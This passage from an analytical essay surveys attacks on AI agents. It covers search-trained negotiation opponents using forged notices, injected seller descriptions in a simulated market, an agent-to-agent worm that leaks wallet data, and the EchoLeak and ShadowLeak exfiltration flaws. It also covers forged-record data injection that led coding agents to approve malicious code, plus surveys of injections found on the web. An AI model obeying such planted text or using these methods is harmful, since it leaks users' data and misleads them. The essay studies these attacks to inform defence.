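where φ is the opponent's prompt, π is the target agent and s is the opponent's profit in one game. The program had no list of known attacks, and no judge labelled any message as deceptive. A prompt that led to polite haggling and a prompt that led to forged system notices competed on the same measure.

Wang and colleagues used four simple games with at most ten turns each. The table gives the opponent's average profit against two of the targets, before and after the search. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, lost the most to the trained opponent in every game, and GPT-5.2 was one of the two hardest to exploit.

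| Game | Stakes | Profit against GPT-OSS-120B | Profit against GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a sum | $100 to divide; each side has costs of $30 | $20.50 → $65.00 | $20.25 → $39.10 |
| Sealed-bid auction | The item is worth $30 to each bidder | $12.20 → $29.15 | $7.62 → $16.80 |
| Sale | Costs the seller $40, worth $80 to the buyer | $29.10 → $60.26 | $17.85 → $36.75 |
| Funding a shared project | Costs $100, worth $70 to each side | $14.50 → $70.00 | $16.50 → $31.30 |

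In the first game, an accepted split leaves $40 of profit for the two sides together. Before the search, the opponent got about half of that from every target, so an ordinary test would have found nothing wrong. After the search, GPT-OSS-120B accepted $5 out of the $100. Its costs were $30, so it lost $25 each time, although it could have refused and lost nothing. In the shared project, it paid the whole $100 for something worth $70 to it.

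In the splitting game, GPT-5.2 lost an average of $13.10 against a copy of itself with a better prompt, which made $39.10. These add up to $26 instead of $40 because a refusal gives both sides zero. GPT-5.2 must therefore have accepted in about 13 of the 20 games and lost about $20 in each of those.

The search found prompts that made the opponent use many familiar bargaining tactics. Some led it to open with an extreme price, mention a cheaper supplier and say that it had to decide today. Others made it ask repeatedly for the lowest price the seller would take. In the shared project, the opponent claimed to have a matching budget capped at $20, then offered another $20 when the target resisted. In the auction, it proposed that both sides bid around $15, then bid $20.

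Wang and colleagues conclude that the opponent didn't rely mainly on prompt injection, but their own examples make this less clear. They sorted the opponent's messages into 21 groups, and about half of the groups involve a fake authority, such as a proctor or an auditor, or an order to disregard instructions. The share of groups is a poor guide to how often the opponent used these tactics, because a group may hold many messages or few. Wang and colleagues also don't break down the losses by tactic, so the dollar figures measure the damage from bargaining, lies and injection together.

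### Hardening the target with its own defeats

Wang and colleagues then used the target model's worst games to improve it. They chose games in which it had done worse than it would have by refusing or, in the auction, games the opponent had won for almost nothing. The model summarised its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules, which the researchers put at the start of its prompt.

With the rules added, every target made a profit against the same opponent in the splitting game. GPT-OSS-120B went from losing $25 to gaining $7, and GPT-5.2 went from losing $13.10 to gaining $9.30, the best result of the six. The few lines of rules mostly stopped the agents from accepting terrible deals but didn't make them good negotiators, since an even split would have given each of them $20.

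This test used the same opponent whose tricks the rules described. A real counterpart could run the search again on the hardened agent. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that most hardened targets hold up against a retrained opponent and that a minority need further rounds, but they give no figures.

### Where hard bargaining ends and injection begins

The test for telling injection from persuasion is whether a message would influence the agent just as much if the agent knew who wrote it. In these cases we also need to ask whether the message is true, to tell deception from hard bargaining.

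Suppose an agent rents out a graphics processor that costs its owner $40 a day, and a buyer sends one of these messages.

| Message | True? | Same force if the agent knows the buyer wrote it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer offers $42, payable at once, and asks for the seller's lowest price | Yes | Yes | Hard bargaining |
| The buyer claims that a rival charges $20 until tonight, but there is no rival | No | Yes | Deception |
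| A notice in the marketplace's name tells the seller to accept offers of $18 to $30 | No | No | Injection |

The first buyer asks openly for private information, and the agent can decline to answer. The second buyer mentions a rival's price, which would matter whoever mentioned it, and the agent's mistake would be to believe the claim without evidence. The third message works only if the agent thinks the marketplace sent it, because a buyer has no authority to approve prices. It can work without telling the agent to ignore anything.

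Some messages are harder to classify. In one of the splitting games, the opponent claimed that a player's surplus was the total minus that player's share, so a smaller share was better. The message reads like technical documentation, but it doesn't impersonate anyone, and the target could have checked it against the rules it already had, so by the two questions it is deception. The repeated airbag message doesn't fit clearly into any category. Even if the airbag really had been missing, the second discount would have been the seller's own mistake.

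Wang and colleagues avoid such questions by defining adversarial behaviour by its outcome, so whatever reliably makes the target worse off counts as a successful attack. This works well for measuring how exploitable an agent is. It would be too broad as a rule for what to block or forbid, because it would treat the first buyer as an attacker for asking a fair question and getting a foolish answer.

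### Why a filter for commands misses most of these losses

A common defence puts a second program between the agent and the outside world to screen incoming text for injections. This filter might catch the marketplace notice, but it has no good way to catch the invented rival, because a buyer with a real rival offer would send the same words. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that with well-developed attacks in general, spotting a malicious input becomes as hard for such a filter as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. A stricter filter would block honest buyers who mention competitors or deadlines.

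Some losses leave no suspicious text to detect. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compared a small model with a version they had trained by self-play. In their example, the two wrote nearly identical pleasantries, but the trained model made offers that went past the other side's limit. In the consumer deals, a buyer's agent could exceed its budget without anyone sending it anything suspicious.

A filter would also change which prompts a profit-seeking opponent uses. If it blocked all forged notices, prompts that relied on them would stop earning money, and a search like Wang and colleagues' would keep those that worked through false deadlines and extreme opening prices.

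OpenAI's alternative is to treat the agent like a customer service worker whom some customers will fool, and to use ordinary software to cap the refunds the worker can give. For the graphics processor, code could reject any price below $40. This would block the sale at $20 no matter what argument persuaded the agent, but it would still allow a sale at $41.

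## Shopping agents that read what sellers write

In the cases so far, the hostile text came from a single counterpart. A shopping agent reads text from many sellers, often before it talks to any of them, and every seller has a reason to influence its choice. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study such agents. Its language-model agents either buy for customers or sell for businesses.

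### How the market works

Bansal and colleagues invented 100 customers and 300 businesses for the larger version of the market. The businesses were either Mexican restaurants or home-improvement contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items plus one or two extras. For example, a customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.

A purchase takes five steps:

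1. The business registers with a name and a description of itself.
2. The buyer's agent runs a search, and the market returns names and descriptions.
3. The buyer's agent writes to some of the businesses to ask about prices and extras.
4. The business's agent answers, and can send a proposal that lists items and prices.
5. The buyer's agent pays for a proposal.

The buyer's agent reads sellers' text at steps two and four. In the manipulation tests, the dishonest text was in the description, so the agent read it before any conversation started. These injections were therefore indirect, although a real seller could also inject directly at step four.

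A purchase satisfies the customer only if it includes everything on the list. The customer's gain is

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, F is 1 if everything fits and 0 if anything is missing, and V is twice the average price of the items. Suppose the wanted dish costs $11 on average. It is then worth $22 to the customer, who gains $12 by buying it for $10 at the right restaurant and loses $10 by buying it at one without live music.

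When sellers were honest and the search returned the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible total gain. With a more realistic search, they did worse when given longer lists. Returning 100 results instead of three cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents talked to more unsuitable businesses and accepted early offers from them.

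### Five dishonest descriptions

The paper counts six manipulation strategies, but one of them is the control, an honest description. The other five were these:

| Tactic | What the business added to its description | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| False authority | Invented awards and certificates | Deception |
| False social proof | Invented reviews and customer numbers | Deception |
| Fear of loss | Warnings about food poisoning at nearby competitors | Deception |
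| Basic injection | A fake end to the description, then a forged system instruction to choose this business | Injection |
| Strong injection | A forged emergency alert that one competitor had closed because of disease and the others were under criminal investigation | Injection with false facts |

Only the two injections depend on the agent mistaking the seller's words for the market operator's. The strong injection also gives the agent false facts to reason from, and the test doesn't separate these two effects. An agent could ignore the order to avoid the competitors and still pay the attacker because it believed the news about the disease.

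### The results by model

Bansal and colleagues measured the average number of payments the manipulating business received, out of a possible 3.0, which would mean the attacker got every sale. Lower scores need to be compared with the control, because an honest business would win some sales too. The score also doesn't measure what customers lost, since a customer steered to the attacker might still get the right meal at a fair price.

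| Model | False authority and social proof | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Virtually no effect | Virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strong version partly worked in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the attacker | Often all payments to the attacker |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments to the attacker | Often all payments to the attacker |
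| Qwen3-4B | More payments to the attacker | Often all payments to the attacker |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few purchases to tell | Too few purchases to tell |

In *Magentic Marketplace*, its blog post about the paper, Microsoft omits the qualifier "often" and reports that the vulnerable models GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B sent every payment to the attacker under injection. It mentions an effect of false authority and social proof only for the two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. A caption also describes GPT-4.1 as much more vulnerable than Gemini, but "GPT-4.1" is probably a mistake for GPT-4o, because the paper lists GPT-4.1 among the resistant models.

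The paper gives one precise figure for Gemini, a drop in the "mean payment" to 1.6 under strong injection, but it is hard to interpret. Microsoft explains in the post that the attack affected payments to the honest sellers, so they probably kept 1.6 of the 3.0 payments, which leaves at most 1.4 for the attacker. If the figure were the attacker's income, the drop would mean the attack had backfired.

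Qwen3-14B paid the attacker very little, but it rarely completed a payment to anyone. An agent can therefore pay an attacker little because it is bad at shopping.

Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, later described Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "nearly immune" to these injections. It still tended to favor the first offer it received, which sellers could exploit without writing anything false. In one of the bias tests, it accepted the first proposal 93.3% of the time, and GPT-4o did so every time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, and they warn that sellers would compete on speed instead of price or quality. The selection rates alone don't measure how much customers lose from this, since a customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equal offers.

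### What the gap between models says about later ones

Huang and colleagues call the vulnerable models "smaller". That fits Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, but OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also older than GPT-4.1, which might explain the difference. Age can't explain everything, because GPT-OSS-20B came out after GPT-4.1 and still failed. With seven models from four developers, the experiment shows that the choice of model matters a great deal, but not why.

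Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted a small set of injections that the researchers wrote in advance. The injections were also conspicuous, with forged system headings and words in capitals. If Ye and colleagues are right that models resist injection mainly by recognising familiar attacks, these were the easiest kind to resist. An attacker who rewrote the description after every failure, as Wang and colleagues' search rewrote its prompts, would be a harder test.

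Huang and colleagues tested unfamiliar arguments in a smaller market with one buyer and one seller. The seller had ten coffee beans that it valued at $4 each, and the buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8. A language model turned 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from negotiation to Soviet history, into about 30,000 bargaining strategies for the buyer. Some were absurd. In one, the buyer cited an international treaty on coffee prices, and in another it claimed that a mathematical property of its payment software made a higher offer impossible.

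When GPT-5 bargained with itself 1,000 times without these strategies, neither side ever lost money. With them, sellers accepted less than $4 a bean in 0.2% of negotiations when they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% on GPT-5 and 17.1% on Qwen3-4B. Familiar tactics, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, mostly failed. Huang and colleagues argue that training had taught the models how to respond to these tactics but not to an imaginary treaty, so they tried to be helpful when given one.

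The stronger models did much better here too, but 0.5% probably understates the risk. It is an average over many different strategies, most of which presumably never worked on GPT-5, and a real buyer would reuse the few that did. However, a price floor in ordinary code would have blocked every loss that Huang and colleagues counted, because they counted only sales below $4.

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, as agents that negotiate for a user against a counterpart that may be hostile. Microsoft reports that the agents remained vulnerable to false authority, social proof, fear of loss and prompt injection, and that in marketplace negotiations most of them gave nearly all the gain to the other side, even with defensive instructions. A good score in the restaurant market is therefore weak evidence of how the next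 model will do in another market. The finding describes the models as a group and comes from a different setup, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 would fail where Sonnet 4.5 succeeded.

### What a market adds to a two-party negotiation

The agent that sold a chair read messages from one buyer at a time. A shopping agent reads descriptions by many strangers in a single search, and it needs only one of them to be hostile. If a share q of sellers plant an injection and the agent reads k descriptions chosen at random, the chance that it meets at least one is

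1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If one seller in a hundred puts an injection in its descriptions, an agent that reads three descriptions from different sellers has a 3% chance of encountering one, and an agent that reads 100 has a 63% chance. The main attraction of such an agent is that it can compare far more options than a person could, but this also increases its exposure to injections.

An agent that sells to the public has the same problem with what buyers tell it. Huang and colleagues recount a *Wall Street Journal* story about an AI that ran a vending machine. Journalists told it they needed a PlayStation for marketing and free snacks for a company event, and presented forged documents. The AI gave away snacks and made deals at a loss.

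A seller can write a prompt injection into a product description once, and it will reach every buyer's agent whose search returns that description. If 10,000 agents read it and it works on 0.5% of them, the seller gains 50 sales at no extra cost. The same odds would hardly be worth the trouble in a single negotiation. Buyers' agents that run on the same model are also likely to share its weaknesses, and a seller can test a description on that model before publishing it.

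Publishing the attack also makes it easier to detect. The market operator can scan every description, and competitors have a motive to report a false one, whereas an injection in a private conversation may leave no trace that anyone but the two parties could find. Text planted on the open web has a similar reach, but no single operator is in charge of all the pages.

In a market, a seller can also lie about its competitors. In a two-party negotiation, the buyer's alternative is usually fixed, such as a $120 chair in a shop nearby. In the restaurant market, the buyer's agent has to find its alternatives by reading and asking. The strong injection interfered with that search by telling the agent not to contact the competitors, who could have denied its claims. If the agent believes that every other restaurant is closed, the attacker doesn't have to make its own offer look better.

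### How one message spreads from agent to agent

Magentic Marketplace's search listed only businesses, so customers' agents had no easy way to pass a bad description on to each other. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a platform where agents can contact each other freely. More than 100 agents, each working for a person, posted in a forum, sent private messages, paid each other and traded goods. They ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5, and a timer activated each one every few minutes.

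In the first attack, the researchers sent one agent a message that presented itself as a relay game. The attack then ran like this:

1. The message enters the first agent's context. It asks for three things: private data from the owner's wallet, a reply containing that data, and a copy of the instructions sent to another agent.
2. The model treats the request as a task and calls the wallet tool. The data is now in its context as well.
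3. The agent sends the data back.
4. It looks in the directory, picks another agent and writes to it. This output contains the instructions.
5. The platform delivers the output as the second agent's input. The second agent is now where the first one was at step one, except that the message comes from a fellow agent and not from the attacker.

Step four makes this a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An ordinary injection ends when the agent has done what the attacker wanted, but here the agent's task includes reproducing the text, so the attacker only needs to send the first message.

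The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data and forwarded the message. It then returned to the first agent and circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached their limits on actions. It used more than 100 model calls, which the victims' owners would have paid for. Huang and colleagues later wrote that messages had passed through more than 100 agents, but the original report gives six, on a platform that had more than 100 in total.

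How widely such a message spreads depends on how many other agents each obedient agent sends it to (k) and the probability that each recipient obeys (p). Each obedient agent produces k × p more on average. If k × p is above one, the number of affected agents grows at each step, and if it is below one, the message eventually dies out. In the relay game, each agent was told to pick one other, so k was 1 and the message could only move along a chain. Six agents in a row obeyed, which would happen less than 2% of the time if each decided independently with a 50% probability of obeying. If each obedient agent sent the message to three others, the number of affected agents could grow even if only 40% of recipients obeyed.

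A request can also spread from agent to agent in different words. In another test, the attacker told one agent that it was a second agent's "onboarding buddy" and should report on that agent's setup. The first agent then wrote its own friendly questionnaire. Over five messages, the second agent revealed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation, and the first agent passed them on. The second agent never received the attacker's words, so a filter on its incoming messages would have checked only polite questions from a fellow agent.

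Checking a request with other agents didn't reliably help, because an attacker can control those agents too. The researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote to the targeted agents about the same fictitious audit and offered the other two as references. Many of the targeted agents complied, and one added the attacker's text to its own system prompt, where it would influence every later conversation. Some refused, including one that replied that several agents making the same claim didn't prove they had any authority.

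Microsoft Research reports these results as case studies, without success rates for each model, so they show that the attacks can work but not how often. It also saw some resistance spread after one agent wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. But false claims spread on the forum too. After the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another, 42 agents wrote 299 comments, some with invented evidence. One agent called the thread a witch hunt, and it received more downvotes than upvotes.

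## Assistants that read hostile emails and web pages

The shopping agents could make payments, and the agents in Microsoft's network could also write to strangers. Many people use an AI just to summarise an inbox or a web page. An assistant that only reads and reports can still harm its user, because its answer may leak private data or be wrong in a way that benefits someone else.

### EchoLeak and the answer that sent data out

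Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that it could make Copilot leak a company's confidential data by sending one email to an employee. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim's account.

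When an employee asks Copilot a question, retrieval software searches the emails and files she can access and copies relevant passages into the model's context. An email can therefore reach the model without the employee opening it. The attacker only has to get the email delivered and make it relevant to something she will later ask about. When she asks, the context contains both the attacker's instructions and the company's confidential passages.

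Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so the attackers used its answer to get the data out:

1. The email contained a request for confidential details, phrased as if for a human colleague. Microsoft's filter for injected commands didn't recognise it. The email also included an instruction not to mention it in the answer.
2. Copilot wrote an answer containing an image. The image's web address pointed to the attacker's server and had the confidential details written into it. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
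3. The program that displayed the answer tried to load the image automatically. To load an image, a program has to request its address, so the request itself delivered the data.
4. A browser rule blocked images from unapproved sites. One approved site was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches content from other addresses, and this service passed the request on.

The employee would have seen at most a broken image. Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to click anything, although she does have to ask Copilot a question. An earlier Copilot flaw did require a click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link in invisible characters. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024.

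Copilot, like Claude's tool for reading web pages, could leak data even though it answered only its user. In Copilot's case, the software that displayed its answers leaked the data, so a filter that checked only Copilot's actions, such as sending a message or changing a file, would have missed the leak.

A company's counterpart in a negotiation would be well placed to use such a flaw. Suppose a supplier emails a buyer every week about a contract they are negotiating. The emails don't look suspicious, and Copilot is likely to retrieve them when one of the buyer's employees asks about the contract. If she asks for the highest price her company would pay, the passage with the answer enters the context alongside the supplier's text. No one has reported such an attack, but it would require only what Aim demonstrated.

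Aim reported the flaw privately. After some partial repairs, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public in June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from incoming outside email. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. That is safer, but it makes Copilot much less useful to a negotiator, who most needs summaries of the other side's emails.

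Microsoft reported no known use of EchoLeak against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US vulnerability database rated it 7.5, but both scores describe what an attacker could have done. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a commercial AI system, but there is no public record of anyone using it except the researchers who found it.

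Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that can search the web and read a user's Gmail, had the same weakness as Copilot. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack in which Deep Research followed hidden instructions in an email to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own network records. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. ShadowLeak too was a demonstration, with no sign of a campaign against real users.

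### What people hide on the public web

Skilled researchers developed EchoLeak, but the injections that other people have planted on the public web are much cruder. In April 2026, two companies published the results of their searches for them.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month, for phrases common in prompt injections. It used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the page around it, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real injections included requests to add useful context to a summary and pranks, such as an instruction to change the AI's tone. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to recommend their business. Others wanted to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading.

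Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete the files on the reader's computer. It considered the deletion commands unlikely to work. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private email, where a counterpart would be most likely to write.

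Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint, describes ten prompt injections found on live websites. One directed an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another led to a donation page. Others were meant to obtain a secret key, delete a backup or make the AI refuse to discuss the page. Some attackers hid the text in comments in the page's code, in its metadata, or in type one pixel high and almost transparent, but at least one left it in plain view.

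Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but some look more like jokes or exercises. One would make the AI write a poem about corn. Another, in a comment labelled "AI funnies", would make it refuse to answer, and Sewani suggests that the label was a disguise. The injection aimed at a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking competition. Sewani writes that every case ends with a real-world action by the AI, but he documents only the hidden text, not any victims.

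Neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Sewani thinks the same wording on several sites points to "organized tooling". Forcepoint sells protection against these attacks, and a simpler explanation is that site owners copy the wording from each other.

Neither Google nor Forcepoint gives the share of injections that were harmless. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, come closer with a much larger count. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mostly from an October 2025 crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, and added results from two services that scan the internet for servers. Of the 31,206 matches, 15,387 were real injections, found on 11,722 pages. They sorted these injections by purpose, allowing more than one purpose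 for each.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI | 8,894 | A request for random numbers or endless text |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | A ban on training AI on the page |
| Exposing bots | 3,096 | A request that any AI include a certain word in its reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | An order to drop the current task and do another |
| Promoting a person, product or source | 1,521 | A request for positive reviews only |
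| Stealing data | 13 | A request for the AI's hidden instructions |

Most of these injections would waste a reader's time or spoil a summary. Theft accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. Adding up the defensive rows wouldn't give the share that is harmless, because the categories overlap and many site owners protect their content by trying to make the AI produce garbage. The 1,521 promotional injections matter most for someone who relies on an assistant's advice, since they are meant to change what a person believes about a product or a job candidate.

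The count also supports the idea that the injections were copied. Khodayari and colleagues traced 95% of the injections to 54 templates, and site operators had written more than three quarters of them. One template appeared on over 1,000 different sites, almost always only once per site.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained injections, in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received the page as plain text complied most often, in up to 8% of cases. When the input kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. So simplifying a page for a model can remove the clues that show which text the page's author hid.

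*Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a more determined attacker. A page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve it. The attacker used invisible text, several languages, and code that assembled the words only after the page had loaded. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad reviewer. Across all its detections, the most common aims were to make the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%) and to destroy data (14.2%). Unit 42 and Forcepoint both report the $5,000 PayPal request on the same website, so their results shouldn't be added together.

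These injections are still rare. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about eight pages in a million in the Common Crawl part of their data. At that rate, an assistant that read 100 random pages per session would encounter one roughly once in 1,200 sessions. But instead of random pages, a negotiator's assistant reads the counterpart's emails, proposals and website, and the counterpart knows who will read them and has money at stake.

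All of these searches also started from known signs of an injection, mostly phrases such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so they would have missed a page that contained only false information.

### Forged records that contain no command

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes a form of data injection that needs no such phrases. The attacker forges details that the agent relies on to understand its surroundings, such as the sender of an email, the number of a button on a web page or the record of a check.

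When software passes an email to a model, it usually puts the sender and the body in separate labeled fields. The mail service fills in the sender field, so the agent has reason to trust it, but the attacker controls the body. Punctuation such as quotation marks and braces shows where each field begins and ends. An attacker can write similar punctuation in the body, followed by what looks like a second email from someone else.

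The difference from an injected instruction can be written down. Let M(I, T, U) be the model's output when it receives instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U, and let A be the attacker's text, which is always in the untrusted part. If an injected instruction works, then

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

and the model behaves as though its user or developer had written A. If the forgery works, then

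M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

and the model behaves as though the mail service or another trusted tool had supplied A. In both cases it mistakes where the text came from.

Ordinary software blocks forged punctuation by marking each quotation mark inside the email's body as plain text. Like the defence against SQL injection, this one doesn't carry over to language models. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 accepted the forgery in 41.8% of cases when the quotation marks were marked this way, and in 38.8% when the attacker used dollar signs instead. The layout of the forgery mattered more than its punctuation. Across the six models tested, a complete fake record worked in 31 to 43% of cases and an incomplete one in 12 to 20%.

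They demonstrated the attack on commercial products:

- **Buttons.** Three web agents, including Claude in Chrome, number the buttons on a page in order. A fake product review contained what looked like a "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent that was only supposed to summarise the reviews clicked it and bought the product.
- **Authors.** A user asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had suggested. A stranger's comment contained a second, fake comment in the maintainer's name, with a harmful command. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted it.
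- **Tool records.** The same three agents had to review a proposed change to a program. The description of the change contained a fake record showing that the agent had already looked at the code and that the code was harmless. The agents approved the real, malicious code without reading it.
- **Email and chat.** ChatGPT and Claude named the wrong person when a user asked who had sent an email. Claude Code, summarising a Slack channel, attributed an ordinary member's message to the channel's administrator.

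The last pair matters most for an assistant that only reads, because the agent took no action and still misinformed its user. But the other cases show that asking the user for approval may not help much. The coding agents asked before running a command, but one described it as the maintainer's suggestion, so the user was judging the command by an explanation that contained the forgery. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click without saying which button.

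On web pages, the forgery fooled GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini every time, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro a third of the time. This part of the test had only 45 cases before the attacks were added, so the models' ranking is less certain than the finding that all six failed fairly often. The button attack didn't work on OpenAI's Atlas browser, which gives each button a random label that an attacker can't predict.

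### Why filters for commands miss them

Choi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 as an agent doing office tasks, such as handling email and bank payments. When the agent had no added defence, 0.2% of 935 injected instructions succeeded, as did 49.1% of 108 forged records. Training models to put instructions above data evidently works against injected instructions, the older attack, but it doesn't teach them to tell which parts of the data to trust.

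Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter that looks for injected instructions in incoming text, detected 326 of the 935 instructions and none of the forged records, which contained no commands.

Another program, AlignmentCheck, compares what the agent is about to do with the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 attacks through, because the agent was still doing what the user had asked. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason only once. A design that tracked the origin of every piece of data stopped all 108, but it also left many ordinary tasks undone.

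The gap between 0.2% for injected instructions and 49.1% for forged records may shrink. The injected instructions came from an existing public test, so developers have had time to prepare for attacks like them, whereas the forged records were new. Ye and colleagues found that models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar ones, which would explain both numbers. If that is the reason, training on forged records would probably lower the 49.1% figure without removing models' underlying confusion about who wrote what.

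The attacker also has to know how the agent lays out its data. Attackers can easily learn this for software that runs on their own computers. For a cloud service like ChatGPT, Choi and colleagues had to prompt the model to reveal the layout. Choi told The Hacker News that this worked, with varying effort, on GPT, Claude and Gemini. He also said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team hadn't heard of any fix. The Hacker News knew of no public report that anyone had used the attack outside research.

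### An accurate summary of a forged offer

Sewani considers a browser assistant that can only summarise to be low-risk, and worries instead about agents that can make payments or run commands. That makes sense if the danger is an unauthorised action. But in a negotiation the user acts on the summary herself, so a manipulated summary could harm her even if the assistant can do nothing else.

Suppose Ana is selling a lathe and would accept $9,000. Carla has offered $11,500. Ana mentions Carla's interest to a second buyer, Ben, hoping he will offer more. Ben emails an offer of $9,500 and, below his signature, adds a fake email from Carla in white text. Ana then asks her assistant to summarise the current offers.

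| Day | Emails Ana received | Emails the model takes her to have received |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Carla offers $11,500 | Carla offers $11,500 |
| Tuesday | Ben offers $9,500, with hidden text below his signature | Ben offers $9,500 |
| Wednesday | None | Carla has found a cheaper lathe and lowers her offer to $9,000 |

The assistant reports that Ben offers $9,500 and that Carla has gone down to $9,000. This accurately summarizes the right-hand column, using each buyer's latest offer and leaving out nothing important, but Ana accepts Ben's offer and loses $2,000.

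No one gave the assistant an order, and it only answered Ana's question. A rule in code against selling below $9,000 wouldn't have helped, because Ben offered more than that. Ana could discover the forgery by opening Carla's emails or writing to her, but she uses the assistant to save herself that work, and whether she checks will depend on how much she trusts it.

Ben could also have told Ana in his own name that Carla was losing interest. Ana would have had good reason to doubt him, because he wants the lathe. Putting the lie in Carla's name removes that reason. This works only if the assistant is wrong about who wrote the words, so it is injection rather than persuasion, even though it contains no instruction.

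The example is invented, and Choi and colleagues did not test assistants on offers. They showed that ChatGPT and Claude could name a forged sender, but didn't report how often this worked. If Ben's trick succeeded 40% of the time, about the rate for GPT-5.2 on broadly similar forged records, Ana's expected loss would be 0.4 × $2,000, or $800. Ben also runs a risk, because Ana will probably sell to Carla if the assistant shows her the hidden text as part of his email.

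A forged record can mislead Ana without impersonating anyone she knows. Suppose she asks for the average price of similar lathes, and the web page her assistant reads lists three sales, at $11,000, $11,500 and $12,000. If someone adds a fake $6,000 sale in a comment on the page and the model counts it, the average falls from $11,500 to $10,125. Choi and colleagues found fake list entries especially hard to stop. Random labels on the data fields, similar to those on Atlas's buttons, prevented many of their other attacks, but the model still included the fake entries when it added up a whole list.

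The same weakness can affect a payment after the two sides have agreed. *SPA* (2026) points out that an agent can follow every step its user intended and still send money to an account number that an attacker planted. An assistant with read-only access can still give its user the planted number to type in.

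## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers of scientific papers

Like Ana's assistant, an AI that reviews scientific papers can only inform people. Before a conference or journal accepts a paper, several reviewers list its strengths and weaknesses and usually give it a score, and an editor or committee then decides. Some reviewers now upload the paper to a chatbot and hand in what it writes. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which more than half of researchers used AI tools for peer review, often against the rules.

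A chatbot's opinion can help a paper get accepted, even though the chatbot can't make that decision, and some authors have tried to influence its opinion with hidden text. Unlike the security researchers who built EchoLeak to demonstrate a flaw, these authors stood to gain if their attacks worked.

### The papers found in July 2025

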